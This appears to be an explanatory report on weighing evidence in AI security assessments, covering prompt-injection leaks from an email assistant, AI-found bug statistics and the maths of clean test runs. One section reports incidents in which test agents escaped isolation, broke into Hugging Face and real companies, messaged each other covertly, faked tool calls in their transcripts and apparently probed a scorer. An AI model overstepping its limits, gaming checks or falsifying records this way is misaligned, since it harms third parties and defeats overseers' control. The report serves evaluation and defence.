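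Even a convincing retest shows only that this message no longer works in these conditions. Developers can often fix an ordinary vulnerability with a small code change, but Sinha and colleagues note that many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have spent more than a decade studying images altered to fool classifiers and have made little progress. The paper recommends treating such a weakness as a class and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability within it. To learn whether other attacks in the class still work, the assessor has to retest with the hidden text reworded, moved to an attachment or translated. A fix outside the model, such as requiring the user to approve every outgoing file, may protect against attacks that nobody has written yet.

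### What reproduction leaves open

None of these steps shows how many customers have the problem. The 30% is the chance that the assistant obeys this message once it arrives. The number of leaks also depends on how many customers receive such messages and use the same settings. Three reports might mean three leaks or three thousand, and the vendor can't calculate a rate from them because customers don't report how many hostile messages did no harm.

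Customers also report only what they notice. A contract in the sent folder is easy to spot, but if the assistant mentions the contract price in an otherwise normal reply, the customer may never complain. The vendor would then conclude that its assistant leaks whole documents but not individual facts from them.

The number of reports can also rise because more people are looking. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, describes what looks like an example from ordinary software, using a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. His company, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, keeps the list. It contains many more vulnerabilities published since 2024 than earlier ones. Garrity links the increase to add-ons for the website software WordPress, after three organisations began cataloguing many more flaws in these add-ons. Attackers may also have become more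 active, but the list alone cannot show how much that contributed to the rise.

Deliberate searches have a different bias. Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data transfer program curl, observes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever run into. Users contact the project when curl does something unexpected, while the problems AI tools find are more theoretical and sometimes unlikely to matter in practice. So neither customer reports nor a systematic search gives a representative sample of a system's flaws.

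A silent model update can mislead the assessor even when the failure recurs. The current system has the flaw, but the original event may have had another cause. An update can also arrive in the middle of a test. If all six failures fell in the first ten of the 20 runs, the assessor should suspect an update, because chance alone would put all six in the same half only about 1% of the time. Alternating runs with and without the hidden text keeps an update from distorting the comparison. If the developer still offers the version named in the customer's log, the assessor should test that version too.

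The customer may also refuse to hand over the contract because it is confidential. The assessor then uses an invented one, which makes the reproduction partly synthetic. If the invented contract leaks, the contents of the real one were not essential. If it doesn't, the contents may have mattered, and the customer may have to run the test on its own premises while the assessor watches.

Anthropic partly addresses the problem of secrecy for bugs that its Claude models find in other people's software by publishing a cryptographic hash of each finding. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this hash is a code computed from details that include the software version and the steps to reproduce the bug. The hash does not reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute it and check that it matches. A customer could do the same with a confidential incident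 report. A match proves that nobody has changed the details since Anthropic published the hash, but not that they were true. It may not prove their age either, because Anthropic (2026) takes the date beside each hash from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared.

### How claims thin out

These AI-found bugs also show how a large set of security claims shrinks as people demand more evidence. The counts fall a great deal even though software bugs are easier to reproduce than AI failures.

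Garrity collected 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery in his report on the first half of 2026. Attackers are known to have exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. He separately examined Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. The project gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported over 23,000 findings. Garrity could link these to 126 published entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and only one of those to a real attack. He concluded that the danger had been real but modest, and that the hype had exceeded the evidence.

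The ratio of one published entry to about 180 findings is not an error rate, because nobody had checked most of the findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the total in May as 23,019, all of them claims by the model, which rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had examined 1,752 of those. They tried to reproduce each bug and reassessed its severity. For the bugs they confirmed, they checked whether a fix already existed and wrote a report for the software's maintainers.

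The reviewers found that 1,587 of the 1,752 bugs they examined (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were of high or critical severity. This is good evidence about those bugs, but it does not justify applying the 90.6% to all 23,019 findings, because the reviewed bugs came from those the model considered most serious. Anthropic's narrower projection applies the 62.4% only to the 6,202 bugs rated high or critical, which gives nearly 3,900. Even this assumes that the bugs still waiting for review resemble the ones already reviewed.

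By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard showed these totals for all severities:

| Stage | Findings | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | A Claude model had claimed to find a crash or vulnerability |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security firm had examined the claim |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm had judged the bug to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Maintainers had received a report |
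| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers had replied |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers had released a fix |

The rows are not a simple sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. It warns that these may contain false positives. The other 1,862 had gone through review.

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the claims they reviewed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that they had reviewed only about 17% of the candidates, so the rate does not measure how many of the rest are valid. Anthropic also defines a true positive broadly, including bugs that others had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach.

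VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions the 94.2% rate because Anthropic had by then marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. This is a fair objection to reading the rate as the share of *new* vulnerabilities, but a weaker argument that the bugs were not real, since two reports of the same bug can both be correct. VulnCheck also counts only 217 fixes, compared with the figure of 629. Cornelißen attributes the difference to a status label in Anthropic's public list, whereas the 629 includes every reported bug that maintainers have fixed, even if they never replied to the report.

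Severity ratings also drop when maintainers assess the findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The maintainers know better how people use their software, so their ratings probably deserve more weight, though they had rated only some of the findings.

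### A real bug that is not a vulnerability

Even a reproducible bug may not be a security problem. In November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with tests to reproduce them. Stenberg reports that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. It classified 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it described.

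Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they classify bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The 91% is close to the confirmation rates of Anthropic's outside reviewers, which suggests that a high rate of real bugs can coexist with a low rate of real vulnerabilities. One project cannot show how common this is. Curl's developers had recently raised their standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 reports as low severity.

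An earlier scan of curl shows why the word "confirmed" needs an explanation. In May, Stenberg received a report made with Mythos that listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", which the model itself had confirmed. After several hours of work, the curl security team classed one as a low-severity vulnerability and another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives describing limitations already covered in curl's documentation.

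Reproducing a customer's finding confirms that the behaviour occurs, but someone still has to check whether the customer allowed it. For example, an assessor can show that an email assistant forwards contracts to a certain address every time, but if the customer set it up to send contracts to an outside law firm at that address, it is working as intended.

### Unpublished and unexploited bugs

A finding may be missing from the public catalogue because its finder has not yet disclosed it. Anthropic follows the software industry's usual convention of waiting 90 days after discovery to publish a vulnerability, or about 45 days after a fix if one arrives sooner. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed bugs of high or critical severity that it had not yet reported to maintainers. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

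Other bugs may never appear in public records, because maintainers sometimes release a fix without a public notice and companies can repair their own products quietly. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, a figure based on a survey of a limited number of partners. Cornelißen notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, so they have no comparable public record to check the partners' total against.

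VulnCheck had counted 442 published entries credited to Anthropic by 9 November, compared with Garrity's 126 in July. Newer scans may explain some of the increase, but it is consistent with many of the earlier findings having been pending. Readers still need not accept every pending finding in advance. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Garrity found in July that more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline, while its public list had not grown since May. The list has since grown from 1,611 entries to 7,349, but most of the candidates are still not on it. A finding without public evidence should stay in a separate category, neither confirmed nor rejected, until someone outside the company can examine it.

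A lack of known attacks is an even poorer test of whether a bug is real. The 1.3% exploitation rate for AI-found vulnerabilities is close to the rate for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, when VulnCheck added about 14 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities for every 1,000 new CVE entries. Treating unexploited bugs as false would mean rejecting almost all CVE entries, including those for bugs that humans found.

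Evidence of attacks also takes time to appear. The vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added to its list in that period had been published a median of 80 days earlier, so a bug published in June had little time to appear in a July report. Some attacks may never be discovered, and a prompt fix can remove the opportunity to attack.

One Glasswing finding was a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections on billions of devices. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview built a working attack that could forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so a fake bank site would have looked genuine. The maintainers have fixed the flaw. It is not one of the two Anthropic-found vulnerabilities that VulnCheck listed as exploited by November.

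## How to weigh a synthetic result against a reproduced finding

Whether a reproduced customer finding is better evidence than a synthetic one depends on the claim it has to support. Many people think the customer finding is always better, because the failure happened in a configuration somebody uses and an assessor has since confirmed it. A failure in an invented mailbox lacks the first advantage and often the second.

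### Where the ranking holds and where it fails

If the claim is only that the email assistant can leak a contract, it matters that the finding came from a customer. A reproduced customer finding shows the failure in at least one deployed configuration, so nobody has to argue that the settings and mail were realistic, as they would with a dummy mailbox. Its relevance also needs no further argument, because at least one user is exposed.

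The second premise is a weaker reason for ranking findings by origin, because assessors can confirm synthetic findings too. They can follow the same steps, usually more easily than in a customer's system, because they own every file in the mailbox. If a confirmed customer finding deserves more weight than an unconfirmed synthetic one, the difference may be due entirely to the confirmation.

The ranking fails for claims about rates, because customers don't count the attempts that did no harm. Even with a count, a single failure can be evidence for a higher or a lower rate, depending on which rates are compared. Kaur calculates this for one harmful output in 520 test prompts. If the true rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the result favours the higher rate by a factor of only about 1.5. If the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the same result favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 7, because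 a system that fails 1% of the time should have failed about five times. An assessor can therefore be certain that a failure happened and still have evidence for the lower of two failure rates.

Synthetic tests can also help estimate the cost of an attack. OpenAI advises evaluators to consider the expected cost per success. If a hostile message costs ten cents to prepare and works one time in twenty, a stolen contract costs the attacker about two dollars. This estimate applies only to the messages the assessor tested, but a customer's report doesn't contain the data needed to calculate one.

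Customer reports are also a weak basis for comparing products. If customers report three leaks from one assistant and none from its rival, the first may only have more customers, or more attentive ones. Ranking by customer findings doesn't help with attacks that no customer has met. A team that works strictly down such a list will reach those attacks last, however much damage they could do.

### The weight of a positive finding

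Under Bayes' rule, an assessor updates the odds that a flaw is real by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the finding is if the flaw is real than if it is not. If a procedure always catches a real flaw and raises a false alarm with probability *e*, a positive finding multiplies the odds by 1/*e*. Kaur gives this ratio for the claim that a model can produce an output at all, so it doesn't apply to claims about how often the model produces that output.

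An assessor who starts with a 10% belief that the flaw exists has odds of 1 to 9. If the false alarm rate is 5%, a positive finding multiplies those odds by 20, to 20 to 9, which raises the belief to about 69%. If the rate is 0.5%, the odds become 200 to 9 and the belief rises to about 96%. The system and the scenario are the same in both cases, so the increase from 69% to 96% comes entirely from better checking.

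A procedure that misses some real flaws loses much less. If it catches only 60% of them and has a false alarm rate of 5%, the ratio falls from 20 to 12, and belief still reaches 57%. For a positive finding, then, effort spent on ruling out false alarms usually pays better than effort spent on catching every flaw. (For a test that finds nothing, the missed flaws matter a great deal.)

Two findings support the same claim, that hidden text can make the assistant send out a file. One is a customer's report with a screenshot. If there was a 20% chance of receiving such a report even without the flaw, perhaps because users forget what they forwarded themselves, the report raises an assessor's belief from 10% to at most 36%. The other is a synthetic finding with a mail-server log, runs without the hidden text and a second tester, which together reduce the false alarm rate to 0.5%. It raises belief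 from 10% to 96%. The customer's report could raise belief to 96% only if the assessor was already about 82% sure.

A finding's origin affects how likely it is to be real before anyone checks it. A customer who has lost a contract has some reason to complain, while an assessor who tries hundreds of invented scenarios has no particular reason to suspect a flaw in any one of them. If only one scenario in 100 exposes a real flaw, a positive result from a test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 17% chance of being real, and even a 0.5% rate raises that only to 67%. The common view is therefore right that synthetic results start with lower odds, but careful checking can overcome that disadvantage.

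It is hard to estimate *e*. An assessor can run the procedure on a system known to lack the flaw and count the false alarms, but Kaur points out that this requires a reference system that really is acceptable. She suggests using an upper bound where no good estimate exists. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.5% takes 598. Few assessors will do 598 runs for one finding, but they can get further by adding a different kind of check. Two checks that each wrongly pass 5% of false findings will together pass only 0.25%, provided that their errors are independent, which they are not if both testers use the same faulty script.

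### Two tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, two companies disclosed that their own security tests had harmed outside organisations. These cases fit neither category in the ranking, because an assessor had invented the tasks but the harm was real, and no customer had reported a failing product.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can build working attacks on vulnerable software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents offline. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the internet anyway. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold material about their tasks, and broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

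OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. OpenAI and JFrog, the maker of the software through which the agents had reached the internet, reproduced the flaws in that software and checked the fixes. Investigators established the agents' conduct from records rather than by reproducing it.

Two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' recorded reasoning. They substantially revised their account after OpenAI gave them a broader set,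 because the first 285 or so had come from a search for signs of the intrusion.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. It could not query the main model involved, and it relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR's scope did not include confirming OpenAI's own report. Because METR's data came from OpenAI, agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

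The first disclosure led to the second, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The tests came from the evaluation company Irregular. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the access open. The most serious incident involved four runs, in which Claude reached a real company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data.

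Both cases are strong evidence that models can break into real organisations under these test conditions, and a poor simulation of the internet cannot explain the result. Claims about whether the models believed their targets were real need more care. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real and carried on, although in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was not. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Only some of these runs are evidence about whether a model will attack a system it believes to be real.

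Anthropic's review also provides a denominator, which customer reports lack. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. UK AISI's July incident involved ten runs in 122, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. But Anthropic counted every run in which Claude *could* have obtained internet access, across many tests, while UK AISI's figure comes from a single evaluation. Neither rate applies to customers, who use the models with safeguards that the companies left out of these tests.

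The incidents also can't be used to rank the models. Anthropic's newest model was the one that stopped, but each of the three faced a different situation, and Anthropic itself warns that this was not a controlled comparison. In OpenAI's case, METR's broader set held 1,074 transcripts from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, but those counts don't show which model was more inclined to join in unless we also know how many agents were launched with each.

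The causes are also less certain than the events. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from this group, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Impossible tasks may well have driven agents to cheat. But agents also joined in more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and only a new experiment could separate the effect of impossible tasks from that of long ones.

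### An incident known only from logs

The attack on Hugging Face was a real incident that went unexplained for several days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, used more than 17,000 logged events to establish that an intruder had reached internal datasets and taken credentials. Hugging Face also concluded that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model they used.

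An investigator needs sound records to show that an event took place. Repeating the attack would have shown only that it was possible, and would not have identified the attacker. Matching records from the two companies identified the attacker. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack, and its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. Such a match would be extremely unlikely if the companies had been looking at two unrelated events, so its likelihood ratio is very large.

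The agents' motive was harder to establish. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR found that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR's account deserves more weight here because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from their actions.

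Even a full transcript may be unreliable if the system being investigated can write to it. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which an agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. All the examples it found were small experiments and easy to spot, though its automated search had missed some. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. An assessor of the email assistant can avoid this dispute by using the mail server's log, which the assistant cannot edit.

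### Rebuilt scenarios and withdrawn versions

An assessor who is not allowed to use a customer's mailbox may build a synthetic copy of the reported event. The copy is as relevant as the original because someone encountered that combination of settings and hostile mail, but it does not count as a second, independent discovery.

A rebuilt scenario is most useful for comparisons that were not possible in the original event. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the harness and system prompt from its commercial products cut this tendency to as little as one hundredth of the baseline. This is useful evidence that the deployed set-up is safer than the one in the incident, but the result is only relative. If half the agents misbehaved at baseline, a hundredfold cut would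 still leave one in 200 misbehaving. OpenAI also describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and as that of its coding tool Codex in another, so readers cannot be sure which configuration it tested.

A flaw reproduced in a model version that has since been withdrawn is still evidence about that version. It is also a reason to test the current version, so the assessor should run the old attack there. The assessor should also find out whether other products still contain the withdrawn model.

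Sometimes nobody can rerun the old version of a model. OpenAI stopped all use of the internal research model on 25 July, so METR had only its transcripts. Anthropic, however, could still question the model involved in a fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the incident dated from January, and the company found it in September after discovering that its first review had missed a set of test sessions.

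SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model, when questioned, described the victim's system as a target built for the exercise 79% of the time and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise the other 21%. In the original run, it considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the target might belong to an unrelated third party. The two results agree, but the original reasoning is better evidence about the attack, because the later answers show how the model interprets the situation when asked. Anthropic adds that many of these behaviours have changed considerably in later models, but the old incident doesn't support that claim, which needs tests of those models.

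### A severe failure with no field case

Suppose a synthetic test shows that one hidden message can make the assistant forward an entire mailbox, but no customer has ever reported this. Because the failure would be severe, less evidence should be needed to justify acting on it, even though its severity doesn't make it more likely to be real.

Under Kaur's decision rule, a developer should release a system only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to *L*, where *L* is the harm from releasing an unsafe system divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay. If an unsafe release would be 100 times as harmful as a delay, the developer should hold back whenever the probability that the system is unsafe is above about 1%. Even the weakly checked finding from the fishing expedition, at 17%, is far above that. The estimate of harm has to reflect how often the conditions for the failure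 arise in use, because otherwise every frightening scenario would block every release.

The lack of a known real-world case is weak evidence of safety when victims are unlikely to notice one. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had detected the break-in.

It is also easy to discount a failure because it happened in a test. OpenAI's agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run using the same improvised message system. On-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop the run. OpenAI now says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, since a large laboratory presumably sees plenty of odd agent behaviour that leads to nothing serious. Still, a rule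 that ranks test failures last would have supported the on-call staff's mistaken advice.

### Incident, exercise and hazard

Two widely used sets of labels classify such cases by different criteria. ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, divides its case studies into "incidents", which happened in the world, and "exercises", which researchers or red teams carried out. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) instead classifies events by harm, calling an event an AI "incident" if an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm, and a "hazard" if it could plausibly do so.

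ATLAS and the OECD can label the same event differently. If a real attacker's message makes the email assistant try to send a contract, and the user notices and refuses, ATLAS's distinction suggests an incident, while the OECD's suggests a hazard. The Hugging Face attack is hard to classify under ATLAS's distinction because it began as an exercise and nobody chose the victim. It is much more clearly an incident under the OECD's definitions. OpenAI also found that an agent had replaced a trusted piece of software in the company's own systems with a tampered copy. This was a hazard because, as far as OpenAI could tell, no other process had run the copy.

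Neither pair of labels indicates how well anyone has confirmed the event. A customer's unchecked complaint and a leak that an assessor reproduced in six of 20 runs could both count as incidents. An assessment record therefore needs an entry for confirmation, separate from the entries for setting and harm.

### Matching evidence to claims

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
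| The failure can happen | One documented case from any source, with the version, the configuration and a check against false alarms | An automated scorer's verdict or an unchecked report |
| The failure matters in use | A customer's configuration, or evidence that the test conditions occur in one | Severity inside an invented scenario |
| A particular system caused a past event | Records that the system could not alter, preferably matching records held by separate parties | A successful rerun |
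| The failure happens at a certain rate | Counts of attempts and failures, with inputs that resemble those in the claimed setting | A number of customer reports |
| One system is safer than another | The same tasks, budget and scoring, with a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | Separate incidents involving each system |
| A safeguard can withstand a given attacker | The strongest credible attack within a stated budget, on the safeguard as configured | Resistance to attacks that customers have already reported |
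| A model tends to act this way unprompted | Varied scenarios, records of its reasoning, and checks on whether it thought the situation was real | One incident, or the model's later explanation |
| The current version still has an old flaw | A new test of the current version | A reproduced finding in the withdrawn version |

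## What a failed attack proves

An assessor sends the same hostile message to the email assistant thirty times, and the assistant never leaks a file. These failed attempts don't prove that the flaw is absent, because a thirty-first attempt or a reworded request might work, whereas a single leak would have proved that the flaw exists once the assessor had ruled out a false alarm. The failures are still evidence that the attack is unlikely to work, and with a few assumptions an assessor can calculate how strong that evidence is.

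### Which security claims evidence can refute

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a breach shows a system was insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. Calling a system secure means that certain bad things will never happen to it, so a year without a breach shows only that none has happened yet.

One successful attack refutes a claim that some defence is sufficient, but no observation can refute a claim that a system is insecure, including the claim that it will be insecure without a particular defence. Herley, for example, had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Anyone who believes that such passwords get guessed can reply that it hasn't happened yet.

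As a result, security advice tends to accumulate. A new attack can justify adding a defence, but no amount of uneventful use can justify dropping one, and Herley argues that organisations end up with measures they have no systematic way to rank. He proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. For example, the claim "When the assistant asks before sending files, fewer than one in 100 of these messages gets a file out" is worth testing because it could turn out to be wrong, whereas no evidence could disprove "Users are unsafe unless the assistant asks first".

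*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on Karl Popper's philosophy of science to propose that security claims should evolve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. On this view, a failed attack is a test that the claim has survived. The test's value depends on how likely it was to expose a false claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance shrinks as *p* grows, and the value of *p* at which it reaches 5% is the upper bound with 95% confidence:

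(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For thirty attempts, the bound is 9.5%. For 520 attempts, the number of prompts in AdvBench, it is 0.57%. When *p* is small, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* and ln 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Nobody seems to know where the rule of three came from. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in their 1983 paper *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) thought surgeons still needed reminding of it, and wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They took published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood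 vessel, and calculated the highest risk consistent with each series. It ranged from 0.4% to 12%. They considered it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare such an operation the method of choice based on one series.

If the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The bound is not an estimate of that rate, which could be zero. Even a low bound may offer little reassurance against repeated attacks. At a rate of 0.57%, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 99.7% chance of at least one success.

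Bounds also mislead when people compare or combine them. A vendor with 100 clean runs has a bound of 3%, and a rival with 1,000 clean runs has a bound of 0.3%. The difference comes entirely from the amount of testing, and both products may fail equally often. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that such bounds are pessimistic and that combining them makes the result more so. For example, if an assessor tests ten kinds of hostile message 520 times each and none gets through, each kind has a bound of 0.57%. Adding these gives a bound of 5.7% on the chance that an attacker who sends one of each succeeds. But the assessor has in effect sent the complete set 520 times without a success, so its bound is also 0.57%.

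Some statisticians would rather start from what people already know about the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when used in a later decision. But in a security assessment, the vendor usually knows the most about the product and also has the most to gain from an optimistic starting point. An assessor who publishes the number of attempts along with the bound lets readers supply their own starting point.

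### How far a clean run should move belief

A product manager deciding whether to release the assistant wants to know how much a clean run should change her mind. The likelihood ratio measures this, as it did for positive findings. Kaur's July 2026 paper is a single-author preprint from a security company's lab, but the mathematics is elementary, as she says, and a reader can check it with a calculator.

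She compares two possible failure rates, an unsafe one (*p*ᵤ) and an acceptable one (*p*ₛ). The likelihood ratio of *n* clean runs is

Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. With 520 clean runs, an unsafe rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073. A manager who thought the system equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable should now put the chance that it is unsafe at about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and that chance is still about 44%, because even a system that fails 0.1% of the time will probably get through 520 runs without a failure.

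Turning the formula around gives the number of runs needed for a given shift in belief. If the ratio has to fall to τ, and *r* is the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe rate, then

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)] ≈ −ln τ / [*p*ᵤ(1 − *r*)]

The required number is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many runs. Kaur's results for *r* = 0.5 are:

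| What the assessor wants from a clean result | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being unsafe fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An unsafe system has less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

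A developer who starts from even odds that the model is safe, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs as many prompts as the last row lists. AdvBench has 520 prompts, which is enough for the other three rows if the unsafe rate is one in 100, but for none of them if it is one in 1,000. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

Comparing two systems takes more test prompts than judging one. Kaur calculates that an assessor needs about 3,679 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 0.5% of the time and the other 1%. A test set can therefore be big enough to give reasonable assurance about one system but far too small to show that it is better than another.

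Kaur states her general result as two theorems about testing with at most *N* independent trials. They place a boundary at a failure rate of about −ln τ / [*N*(1 − *r*)]. Above this rate, some number of clean runs within that limit is enough to reach the chosen threshold, and below it no number is. With 100,000 trials and a threshold of a factor of two, the boundary is about 1.4 failures in 100,000. For rarer harms, she wants the field to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

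This is good advice at current budgets, but "none" is a strong word because the limit depends on money. If a run costs ten cents, 100,000 runs cost $10,000, and some developers could easily pay for a million. Writing a million substantially different attacks is probably harder. The boundary also depends on the acceptable rate. If that rate is close to zero, the required numbers are about half those in the table, and if it is only a tenth below the unsafe rate, they are about five times as large.

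Kaur mentions that an assessor can cross the boundary with fewer runs by counting a more common event. The assessor of the email assistant could count every message the assistant drafts to the stranger, sent or not. Drafts are presumably more common than leaks, so it takes less testing to show that they are rare. The assessor must then argue that a system that rarely drafts such messages also rarely sends them.

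### Can a clean run outweigh a failure?

Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. Her arithmetic is right, but the two results conflict less often than her claim suggests.

If an unsafe system produces harmful output at a rate of *p*ᵤ per prompt and a safe one at *p*ₛ = *r* × *p*ᵤ, the likelihood ratio (unsafe to safe) for exactly one harmful output in *n* prompts is (1/*r*) × [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]^(*n* − 1). A run with no harmful output carries equal weight in the opposite direction when *p*ᵤ is about ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)], which is 0.133% for 520 prompts and *r* = 0.5. If *p*ᵤ is higher, the run with no harmful output is the stronger evidence.

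If the unsafe rate is about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate, a single failure is no evidence either way. At higher unsafe rates, a single failure is evidence for the acceptable rate, as in the earlier example of one failure in 520. The table shows how much each result changes the odds when the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate.

| Unsafe rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
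| 0.01% | 1.03 times, towards acceptable | 1.9 times, towards unsafe |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times, towards acceptable | 1.5 times, towards unsafe |
| 0.2% | 1.7 times, towards acceptable | 1.2 times, towards unsafe |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times, towards acceptable | 1.8 times, towards acceptable |
| 1% | 14 times, towards acceptable | 6.8 times, towards acceptable |

Kaur gives the clean result its advantage of 1.4 (on a logarithmic scale) at an unsafe rate of 1%, where both results are good news. She notes the change of direction in the body of her paper, but in the abstract she says only that a clean result outweighs a single failure.

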